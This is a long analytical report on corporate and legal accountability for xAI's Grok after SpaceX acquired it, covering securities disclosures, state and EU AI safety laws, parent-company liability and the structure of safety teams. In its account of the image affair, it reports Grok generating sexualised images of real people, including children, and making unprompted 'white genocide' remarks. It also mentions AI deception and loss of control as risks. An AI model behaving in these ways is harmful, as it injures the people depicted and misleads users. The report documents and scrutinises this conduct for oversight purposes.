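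A company sets money aside when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The total falls when the company pays a settlement, wins a case or revises an estimate, so the fall is not evidence that Grok had become safer. A lawsuit that SpaceX expects to win, or whose cost it cannot yet estimate, may add nothing to the total even if the underlying harm was serious.

The total also covers very different disputes. Swift (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, listed content moderation, privacy, patents and Grok's sexualised deepfakes among the matters in the quarterly report. A patent dispute could easily account for more of the reserve than any harm a model caused.

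### What Alphabet and Meta report about their laboratories

SpaceX reports more about the finances of its AI business than Alphabet or Meta does. Under American accounting rules, a segment is normally a part of the company that can earn revenue and whose results the top executive regularly reviews. An AI lab that mainly supplies models to other parts of the company may not qualify as a segment.

Alphabet's main segments are Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, which includes the self-driving car company Waymo. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models separately, under "Alphabet-level activities", along with philanthropy, some legal and finance costs, and certain fines. These activities lost $10.5 billion in 2024. Investors cannot tell how much of that Google DeepMind spent, or how much went on safety.

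DeepMind's British subsidiary files its own accounts in the United Kingdom, which include its costs and staff numbers. This is a small advantage of keeping a separate legal company. But readers can learn little about the laboratory as a business from these accounts, because they cover only part of Google DeepMind and much of the subsidiary's income comes from other Alphabet companies.

Meta has two segments: Family of Apps, which includes Facebook and Instagram, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Investors could see that Reality Labs lost $17.7 billion in 2024, but Meta gives no comparable figure for its AI laboratory. Neither company's accounts would show a sharp cut in spending on safety tests.

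Google publishes safety information about its models outside its financial reports. Separate accounts for Google DeepMind would be useful mainly for comparing its spending on safety with its spending on making models more capable, and only if Alphabet reported both figures separately.

### What SpaceX warned investors about Grok

The main AI risk factor in SpaceX's June filing covers Grok and X together, and is unusually direct about two Grok features, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. SpaceX described these modes as harsher and more irreverent than its standard products. It said they carried heightened risks of explicit content, misinformation, non-consensual imagery and abusive material, which could lead to lawsuits, bans and the loss of advertisers.

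SpaceX also told investors that authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children. It listed a large Irish inquiry, opened in February 2026, into how its AI business handled personal data, and an American inquiry into how companies test chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It said it could lose access to some markets, as had already happened.

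This warning is more informative than a vague statement that AI is risky, because an investor could learn from it that SpaceX was offering features it knew were more likely to cause harm. But it deals with what the harm might cost SpaceX, and omits how often the modes produce illegal images, what tests SpaceX ran on them, and who decided that their appeal to users justified the risk.

SpaceX treated AI safety laws in much the same way. It named AI laws passed by the EU, California and New York, and warned that such laws could raise its costs or make it delay, change or withdraw products. In the risk factor, SpaceX lists "AI deception" alongside bias and toxicity but doesn't say whether it has seen Grok deceive anyone, which a safety researcher would regard as one of the most important questions about a powerful model.

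The passage on cybersecurity shows the same difference in purpose. SpaceX warned that someone might steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and described this as a possible loss of valuable intellectual property. Stolen weights would also let a criminal run the model without its safeguards, which could harm other people much more than the theft harmed SpaceX.

SpaceX was more specific about rockets. It told investors that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had declared a mishap after several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, and that the rocket could return to flight only once the FAA was satisfied about public safety. It also acknowledged that an accident could kill people. SpaceX may find rockets easier to explain, but the FAA's power to stop launches also gives investors a reason to care about each failed test. If a regulator could similarly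 block the release of a new version of Grok, a failed safety test would be much more likely to count as material.

A prospectus also contains reasons to buy the shares. SpaceX said that about 117 million people a month used Grok's features and that access to posts on X improved Grok's "truth-seeking" abilities. It also said it believed that Grok could provide the most objective and relevant insights. Calling this a belief offers some legal protection, but not complete protection. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If SpaceX had internal tests showing that Grok was unusually biased, investors could argue that it should have disclosed them or dropped the claim.

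### What critics asked SpaceX to disclose

Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, published a letter to investors in May 2026, before SpaceX had made its prospectus public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI and The Midas Project also signed it. According to WIRED, the groups warned of "unpriced risks" at xAI and asked SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep developing the most advanced models. If so, the groups wanted it to publish a safety and governance plan.

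The first request was sensible because SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. An investor could reasonably wonder whether xAI was still a serious AI developer or mainly a supplier of computing capacity, and its safety risks would be very different in each case.

The groups also pointed to Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide", its sexualised images, and a report that xAI had only two or three people working on safety in January. Adler asked how much it might cost xAI to manage these risks responsibly. It may cost little by SpaceX's standards. Hiring 200 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 3 per cent of the AI segment's 2025 operating loss. Delaying models for longer tests would probably cost more. But the possible cost of leaving these risks unmanaged is a stronger argument to investors than the cost of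 managing them.

It is also unclear whether all these risks were "unpriced". Newspapers had covered the Grok images for months, so investors could take them into account. The small size of the safety team was less widely known and harder for outsiders to interpret. The letter acknowledged some progress, including an expanded agreement to let the American government test xAI's models before release.

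SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED. SpaceX partly answered the first question in its June filing, when it told investors that it still trained its own models and competed with other AI companies. But neither its warnings about Grok nor the litigation reserve in its first quarterly report was a safety plan. Guidelight can take little credit for the warnings, because Satter, Wang and Dastin had reported for Reuters on 23 April that a draft prospectus already said SpaceX might lose access to markets over Grok's images.

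SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, went to the SEC instead. On 6 May it asked the agency to examine the reliability of SpaceX's financial disclosures, the independence of its auditor and its dealings with Musk's other companies, according to Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, but it was concerned that many people would end up holding them unwillingly, as could happen to members of pension plans that track a market index.

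SOC wrote again on 16 June, four days after the listing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports SOC's complaint that the 3 June amendment did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. The amendment also left out Musk's March statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC thought these events should have made SpaceX consider an impairment test, which checks whether assets are still worth what the accounts show.

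The departures seem important enough for investors to expect a clear account of them, because an AI developer depends on a small number of researchers and AI was central to what SpaceX was selling. SpaceX could reply that Musk's post and the departures were already public, and that it had warned of continuing changes in personnel at its AI business. That would be a reasonable legal defence, but telling investors who had left and who was now in charge would have served them better.

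The impairment argument is weaker. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX would normally have recorded xAI's assets at their existing book value rather than at the $250 billion merger price. The drop in value SOC had in mind might therefore have little effect on the balance sheet, unless it also affected older assets such as those from the purchase of Twitter.

The SEC declined to comment on SOC's letter, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. SOC hoped to learn more from the SEC staff's questions to SpaceX, which became public on 13 July. The staff's first letter contained 56 comments, considerably more than in a typical offering, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. That suggests a thorough review, but the number could reflect the complexity of the business and its accounts, and possibly none of the comments concerned AI safety.

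### What investors gained from the listing

As a private company, xAI had to publish almost none of the information about it that appears in SpaceX's filing, such as its losses, its litigation reserve and its own assessment of Grok's riskier modes. The filing leaves some things unexplained, but MLex's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* described its disclosures about Grok's legal risks as "unvarnished". SpaceX must now also update investors every quarter.

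Voluntary promises had been a poor substitute for enforceable rules. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI and other developers committed to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. xAI still released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report (Fortune, 2025). It published one in August, but the Seoul commitments gave nobody the power to fine it for the delay.

The SEC can penalize a listed company for misleading investors about safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it knew a flight-control system posed an ongoing safety problem. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. Neither admitted or denied the findings. If Musk assured SpaceX's investors that Grok had passed tests it had failed,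 the SEC could bring a similar case.

The Boeing case only partly supports the argument for listing. The SEC penalised Boeing for misleading reassurance, not for designing an unsafe aircraft. Listing makes what a company says more reliable, but it may discourage the company from volunteering more. If it says little about its safety tests, it makes fewer statements that investors and regulators could prove false. SpaceX's lawyers may therefore prefer a general warning to a detailed report on Grok, particularly if the law doesn't require the report.

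### Whether risk warnings inform anyone

Satter and colleagues explain that companies include risk factors both to alert investors to possible problems and to help protect themselves from later lawsuits. Seeking protection from lawsuits encourages companies to mention every risk they can think of, serious or not, which makes it hard for readers to tell which ones worry the directors.

Warnings can still be useful if they are specific. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies' risk factors included details such as names, places, dates and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific warnings. This suggests that investors learned something from those warnings. By that standard, SpaceX's discussion of the two Grok modes and the Irish inquiry is useful, while its passing mention of AI deception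 is not.

Changes between reports may reveal more than the warnings themselves. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that companies that substantially reworded their annual and quarterly reports tended to have lower share returns afterwards. Investors were apparently slow to notice the changes. Someone following Grok's safety should therefore compare each SpaceX report with the last one and ask why a warning was added or removed.

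The wording of a risk warning also matters legally. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it knew that it already had. SpaceX avoided this problem by telling investors that it had already lost access to some markets. The threat of a lawsuit can make companies warn investors more honestly, at least about events that have already become public or expensive.

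Disclosure rules do less to reveal disagreements inside the company. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, a former xAI engineer claims that he lost his job after repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias. His allegations are unproven. Investors would normally hear about such a dispute from a lawsuit or a journalist, because a single employee's objection will rarely look material to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

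SpaceX could make its warnings much more useful without publishing instructions for misusing Grok. It could tell investors whether it tests each major model for severe risks, whether it has ever released one that failed, and who has the authority to delay a release. Investors could then ask better questions about the risks they were taking. They probably wouldn't use the answers to demand more caution, though, since few of them have voted for AI oversight at other companies.

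## Which company answers to AI safety laws

Securities law makes a listed company discuss a dangerous model mainly when the danger could cost shareholders money. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to publish safety information whether or not it matters to investors. The three American laws apply to whoever trains a model, while the European law can also apply to a company that sells a model it had someone else build. For Grok, this difference could determine whether SpaceX itself has to comply or only owns a company that does.

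### California's law and the developer's affiliates

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must publish a short report when releasing the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

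Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escapes control.

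A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. Without this rule, a corporation could put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales and avoid most of the law. The rule would probably have made xAI a large developer even if SpaceX had never bought it, because Musk controlled both companies and SpaceX's revenue was far above the threshold.

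A developer's affiliates do not take on its duties. SpaceX's revenue helps make xAI a large developer, but xAI must write the framework and follow it. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue xAI. To sue SpaceX under the same law, the attorney general would have to show that SpaceX itself had trained the model or started to. That might be possible if SpaceX's own staff ran the training, but outsiders can't tell which company employs the people who train Grok.

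The framework must describe the developer's internal governance, but the developer decides what that governance is and doesn't have to name a responsible executive or involve the parent's board. The law lets employees make anonymous safety reports, but these need only reach the developer's officers and directors, whom the parent chose if the developer is a subsidiary.

California considers the parent company's size when deciding who must comply, but caps the penalty at $1 million per violation regardless of size. SpaceX took in that much revenue about every 28 minutes in 2025.

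### New York's ownership statement

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions of a developer and an affiliate. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

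New York also counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, so the state could argue that a parent and subsidiary that trained a model together were a single developer and that both had to comply. No court has considered this argument. Another clause helps companies by preserving a developer's right to claim that someone else was responsible for a disaster. If Tesla put Grok in its cars and a disaster followed, SpaceX and Tesla could each claim that the other was responsible.

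New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, with stricter rules for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who holds at least 5 per cent of the developer, along with earlier holders from the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement need only name holders of 50 per cent or more.

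SpaceX's listing therefore reduced what New York will learn about Grok's owners. The disclosure would have to name SpaceX, because it owns all of xAI. It might not have to name Musk, who has about 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes but only about 46 per cent of its shares, because the law does not specify which of these counts as an "interest". Leaving him out would withhold little information, since SpaceX's filings give both figures.

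New York's public list of developers that have filed may be the more useful part. It should show which legal company SpaceX regards as the developer of Grok, which its brand names don't reveal. A developer must also file again whenever the model changes owners, so the state should find out if SpaceX moves Grok from the subsidiary to itself.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois law is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year.

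The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to give its auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff real authority to carry out its safety rules. This assessment could expose a subsidiary whose head of safety has to defer to someone at the parent company.

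The law is weaker on the auditor's ties to the rest of the group. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the ban doesn't mention affiliates. An accounting firm that earned large fees from SpaceX's rocket business could arguably still audit xAI. The auditor may also have trouble getting the records it needs if the parent company made the important decisions. xAI would have to hand over its own records, but SpaceX could argue that its board minutes belonged to a different company.

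### The European Union's broader definition

The EU's AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* includes a company that develops a model and one that has a model developed and places it on the market. The full definition also refers to doing so under the company's own name or trademark. A parent that commissions a model from its subsidiary and sells it under the parent's brand could therefore be the provider.

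After the July 2026 change of name from xAI to SpaceXAI, the European Commission would therefore have a better argument for treating SpaceX as the provider of SpaceXAI's models. The new name does not prove that SpaceX is the provider, and the LLC could still be the company that signs the contracts with customers.

Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter is more specific about corporate responsibility than the American laws. A company that signs the chapter must assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the organisation. The board or one of its committees oversees the risks, a senior executive is responsible for managing them, and other staff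 monitor the work and check it independently.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but Meta must still obey the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the first published list of signatories.

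Assigning board oversight was simpler for xAI when it signed the code, because it was then a separate company with its own board. A wholly owned LLC may have no comparable board, or its board may consist of the parent's managers. SpaceX's board would be the natural replacement, but the two committees it planned at its listing had no stated role in AI safety. If SpaceX relied on the LLC's managers instead, xAI could follow the wording of the code even though the managers the code was supposed to restrain would be overseeing themselves.

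The Commission can also examine a model directly, by appointing independent experts and obtaining technical access to it. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August 2026. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk or, if necessary, withdraw the model. This comes much closer than anything in the American laws to the safety accountability missing at SpaceX, because officials whom Musk cannot dismiss can see the evidence and act on it.

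| Law | Company it binds | Role of the parent's revenue | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whoever trains the model | Counts towards the $500 million threshold | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Whoever trains the model | Counts towards the $500 million threshold | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whoever trains the model | Counts towards the $500 million threshold | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
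| EU AI Act | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed and markets it | Probably raises the maximum fine | Commission evaluation with independent experts | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How large a European fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of "their annual total worldwide turnover", or €15 million if that is higher. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be $96 million if the Commission can count only the AI segment's $3.2 billion, and about $560 million if it can count the whole SpaceX group's $18.7 billion, which includes rockets and satellites.

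Which figure applies is not settled. Article 99 of the same law, which covers other offences, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* shows. In European competition law, an undertaking can include a parent and all the subsidiaries it controls, and the EU's Court of Justice has used the same meaning for data protection fines. Article 101 refers instead to the provider's turnover. xAI could argue that lawmakers chose a different word on purpose, so only its own revenue counts.

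Freshfields' guide to the fines, *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, describes the maximum under both articles as a percentage of group turnover, without discussing the difference in wording. This is a law firm's interpretation, not a ruling, but the Commission will probably agree with it. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was considering whether to count the revenue of Musk's other companies, including SpaceX, when fining X under the EU's law on online platforms. That law also bases fines on the provider's turnover, and SpaceX did not own X at the time.

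As the AI business grows, it makes less relative difference whether a fine is based on its turnover or the whole group's, although the gap in dollars is widening. If SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 continued for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $310 million based on the AI segment's revenue and about three times as much, $940 million, based on the group's. The first figure is approximate because the segment is an accounting category and may include sales by several legal companies.

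The choice of company matters much less for Alphabet, because Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. The maximum fine would be about $12 billion whether the Commission chose Google or Alphabet. An AI laboratory with little revenue of its own can therefore expose its owner to a very large fine.

### When a parent is liable for its subsidiary

The fines above are for breaking safety laws. People injured by a model would normally sue for damages, and limited liability would restrict how much they could collect from the parent. A company's owners can lose what they invested in it, but they do not have to pay its debts. If a subsidiary with $250 billion of assets caused $300 billion of harm, at least $50 billion of that harm would go uncompensated, even if the parent could easily pay.

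The protection matters mainly in a catastrophe, or if the parent has already moved the valuable assets out of the subsidiary. As xAI's only owner, SpaceX would bear the cost of smaller claims anyway.

The leading American case on when a parent company must pay is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, owned a chemical plant in Michigan that badly polluted the soil and groundwater. The federal government wanted CPC to help pay for the clean-up. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a parent is not liable merely because it controls a subsidiary. A parent can choose the subsidiary's directors, supervise its budget and set general policy without taking on the subsidiary's debts.

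The court left claimants two ways to hold the parent liable. They can persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil, for instance because the parent used the subsidiary to commit fraud. Or they can show that the parent is liable for its own conduct because it ran the polluting plant itself, by managing or directing the work that dealt with waste or environmental rules.

This is difficult to prove when people work for both companies. Under *Bestfoods*, courts presume that an officer of both is acting for the subsidiary when he makes decisions about its business. If Musk were an officer of both SpaceX and xAI and ordered the release of a dangerous version of Grok, a court would probably start by treating the order as xAI's decision. An order from a SpaceX manager with no position at xAI would be better evidence against SpaceX. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to look again at the role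 of a similar person at CPC, who dealt with the subsidiary's environmental problems without working for it.

*Bestfoods* was about a pollution law, so it would not strictly decide a case about AI, but courts have applied the same general principles elsewhere. Under those principles, claimants have a better case against a parent that examines each model and decides whether to release it than against one that leaves the subsidiary alone, even though the first parent does more to prevent harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the parent to stay out of the decisions its directors ought to be checking.

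### Whether the protection makes companies less careful

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied pollution after the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling. Before the ruling, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's clean-up. In some regions, a parent's control over its subsidiary could be enough, while courts elsewhere already required more. *Bestfoods* therefore gave parents much stronger protection in some regions and changed little in others.

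Akey and Appel compared changes in toxic emissions at subsidiaries' plants where the protection had grown with changes at plants where it had not. This removes the effect of anything that altered emissions everywhere, such as a recession. If emissions rose by 9 per cent in the first group and 2 per cent in the second, the ruling would account for about 7 percentage points of the first group's increase.

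In one study, giving parent companies stronger protection from liability increased their subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent. The plants were apparently investing less in technology to reduce pollution, because the parent would bear less of the cost if something went wrong. They didn't seem to be producing more.

This is fairly good evidence that liability affects how careful a corporate group is, since the companies did not choose when the ruling came or which regions it affected. Safety testing resembles pollution control in that it costs money now and mostly prevents losses to other people later. But the percentage can't be applied to AI, because chemical companies faced a well-established law that made polluters pay, and nobody yet knows how courts will treat most of the harm an AI model might do. The study also compared subsidiaries with other subsidiaries, so it did not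 measure what happens when a parent turns a subsidiary into a division.

### If SpaceX dissolves the subsidiary

If SpaceX dissolved xAI's holding company and the companies beneath it and ran the business itself, it would lose the protection *Bestfoods* gives parent companies for any harm Grok caused afterwards, and victims could seek compensation from all of SpaceX's assets. SpaceX would also clearly be the provider under the AI Act, and the maximum fine of $560 million would apply even on the narrower interpretation of turnover.

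If SpaceX dissolved the subsidiary, existing claims against it should survive, but how creditors could pursue them would depend on the method. If the subsidiary legally merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would take on its debts. If SpaceX instead wound it up and took its assets, creditors could normally pursue those assets, and might argue that SpaceX was liable as the successor because it carried on the same business.

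The state laws could briefly fail to cover SpaceX. They apply to a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and SpaceX might argue that it only acquired the current version of Grok from the company that trained it. That argument would fail if the companies had legally merged, and it would no longer help once SpaceX began to train the next version.

Dissolution would therefore improve accountability only in that a claimant or regulator would know whom to pursue. It would not give SpaceX's directors more power over Musk, and SpaceX could move the AI staff into other teams until nobody outside the company knew who had approved a release.

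### The Grok image affair

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and the images spread across the platform. Satter and colleagues describe images of women, and sometimes minors, in revealing bikinis or underwear, or in degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, but this denial did not cover the images of children in underwear that people had complained about.

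xAI introduced restrictions in January. It said it blocked requests for sexualised images of real people and stopped users from generating them where they were illegal. The restrictions slowed the flow without ending it. Reuters found in February that Grok still produced such images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented, and NBC News found more in April.

None of the three state AI laws would have covered the affair, even if all had been in force, because sexualised images do not fit their definition of catastrophic risk. Authorities relied on older laws about online platforms, personal data and sexual abuse, which led them to different companies.

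| Authority or claimant | Initial target | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | X | Illegal content on the platform |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | X's Irish company and X.AI LLC | Use of personal data |
| European Commission | X | Duties of large online platforms |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's Irish company | Use of personal data |
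| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | X Corp. and xAI | Use of personal data |
| Paris prosecutors | X, and Musk personally | Suspected crimes, including complicity in distributing child abuse images |
| Attorney General of California | xAI | Creation and spread of the images |
| Ashley St. Clair, an American writer | xAI | Images of herself |

Regulators of online platforms pursued X because it had distributed the images, while California and St. Clair pursued xAI because it had made the model. The choice of company made little difference to claimants in this case, since xAI had owned X since March 2025 and the same group would pay any fine or damages.

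None of these cases initially targeted SpaceX. Most began before it bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The British data inquiry opened the next day and the Irish one two weeks later, but both still named the companies that ran the services. xAI remained a subsidiary, so the merger did not move its older liabilities to SpaceX. Claimants might now have an argument against SpaceX over images that Grok made after the merger, but they would have to show that SpaceX's own managers had decided how Grok should handle requests for such images.

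The merger may also have raised the maximum fines. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is higher. It also lets Ofcom hold a parent company, or an individual who controls the company running a platform, jointly liable for a breach. Ten per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue would be about $1.9 billion. Ofcom has strong reasons to set a fine far below the maximum, but it could hold a parent company liable without proving the kind of direct involvement that *Bestfoods* requires.

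A court in Brazil had already treated two of Musk's companies as one economic group. In 2024 X refused to obey orders from a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes. He blocked the platform, froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and took money from those accounts to help pay X's fines. SpaceX did not own X then, and many lawyers criticised the decision, but it shows that a company's separate legal form protects its owner only where the local courts respect it.

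When SpaceX first published its prospectus in May, it attributed Grok's legal risks to its xAI subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Satter and colleagues could not establish whether regulators might shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI, a difference that matters a great deal to Starlink's customers.

The quickest penalties were bans on the product. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January without having to decide which company was at fault. The formal cases have been much slower. In late April, investigations were still open in Britain, Canada, Brazil and California, and Musk had just ignored a summons from French prosecutors. SpaceX's June filing still described several inquiries as under way. It is unclear which have ended since, or whether any has led to a fine.

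The affair only modestly supports the idea that corporate structure lets companies escape responsibility. Regulators found a company to investigate within weeks. They had more difficulty stopping the behaviour, and there is no public sign that they learned who inside xAI had approved the feature or what tests it had passed.

### What the White House accord adds

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is meant to make those internal decisions easier to check. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and both report to an independent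 board committee.

According to Business Standard, the first layer covers training as well as deployment, and companies must try to keep their models from hacking into other systems. Covering training could catch dangers before a release, which a fine or lawsuit usually cannot do. But the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Each company can choose an auditor it finds agreeable and settle with it what to test, so outsiders would struggle to compare the results.

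Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that might later become law. But California forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so its attorney general could seek a penalty if a company lied about complying with the accord, for example by inventing a favourable audit. A company that ignored the accord and said nothing about it would face less legal risk.

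The accord is also vague about corporate groups. Hindustan Times lists Musk among the signatories as chief executive of xAI and Sundar Pichai as chief executive of Google. Both businesses belong to listed parents, and the independent directors sit on the parents' boards. A committee of xAI managers would hardly be independent of SpaceX, so the sensible interpretation is that SpaceX's board should appoint xAI's committee and Alphabet's board should appoint Google's.

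If such a committee only received reports and asked for improvements, SpaceX would face little legal risk under *Bestfoods*, because that is normal supervision by a parent company. A committee that approved or blocked particular versions of Grok would be more useful, but it would also make SpaceX look more like the company running the model. SpaceX's lawyers may therefore prefer the weaker committee.

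Little is public about what the signatories have done since September, apart from their meeting with the White House and the deadline it set for the external auditor. Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Alphabet and Meta already had committees that might serve, so SpaceX had the most to change. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting on 29 September but did not sign the unenforceable promise on their companies' behalf.

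## Safety teams inside a larger company

The White House accord relies on an internal team at each company to check that the company is monitoring its models properly. The team's influence depends on whom it reports to and who must follow its decisions. A safety team that reports to the chief executive can raise any concern with him, but the engineers may still be free to ignore it. A more junior team can have more influence if nobody can release a model without its signature.

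### What gives a safety team its standing

An auditor with access to the company's records could learn more about a safety team from five things than from its size or how well known its leader is, the measures outsiders tend to use.

| Part of the team's standing | What an auditor would check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who sets the team's pay and can overrule its findings | The head of safety reports to the person whose launch date is at risk |
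| Power to delay a release | Whether a model needs the team's approval, and who can override a refusal | An executive can override it without giving written reasons |
| Budget and computing power | What the team actually received, compared with what the company promised | Other teams take the computers before a launch |
| Access to the board | Whether the team meets directors without executives in the room | Executives edit the team's reports first |
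| Protection from dismissal | Who must approve the dismissal of safety staff | The manager they criticise can dismiss them |

It is worth checking whether safety teams receive the resources they are promised. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control future AI systems. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the company had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests, citing people familiar with the matter.

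Protection from dismissal supports the other four parts. A head of safety will rarely block a release if the chief executive can immediately dismiss her. American banking rules address this partly by having the chief risk officer of a large bank report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The state AI laws require nothing similar, although auditors in Illinois will have to assess whether senior staff have real authority.

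When an AI developer belongs to a larger company, its head of safety also has to persuade two sets of executives. The developer's chief executive may agree to delay a release, but the parent company may still insist on the original date because it has already promised the model to customers.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI developer could do the same. The first line is the people who build the models and are responsible for the resulting risks. The second line is specialists in risk, law and safety, who advise the builders, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

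Suppose a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. The builders would train it to refuse such requests, and the safety specialists would run their own tests and judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Internal auditors would later check whether the specialists ran the tests as described and whether an executive overrode them. Schuett argues that dividing the work this way would help a company find risks that nobody was handling and help its directors oversee management.

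In "Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI", Jonas Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that the three lines model works. Many British banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". One reason was that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI developer could make the same mistake by setting up risk and audit teams but giving only the builders any influence.

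Safety teams at AI developers often do the work of the first two lines of defence at once. The researchers who design a model's safeguards may also judge whether those safeguards are adequate, because few other people understand them. This is efficient, but it means the assessment isn't independent.

A large parent company could help with the third line, internal audit. Alphabet and Meta already have internal auditors who answer to the board's audit committee and whose careers do not depend on the head of the AI laboratory. Most presumably know more about accounting than about language models, so they would need specialist help. An independent startup would have to create an internal audit function from scratch.

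### Who led safety at xAI

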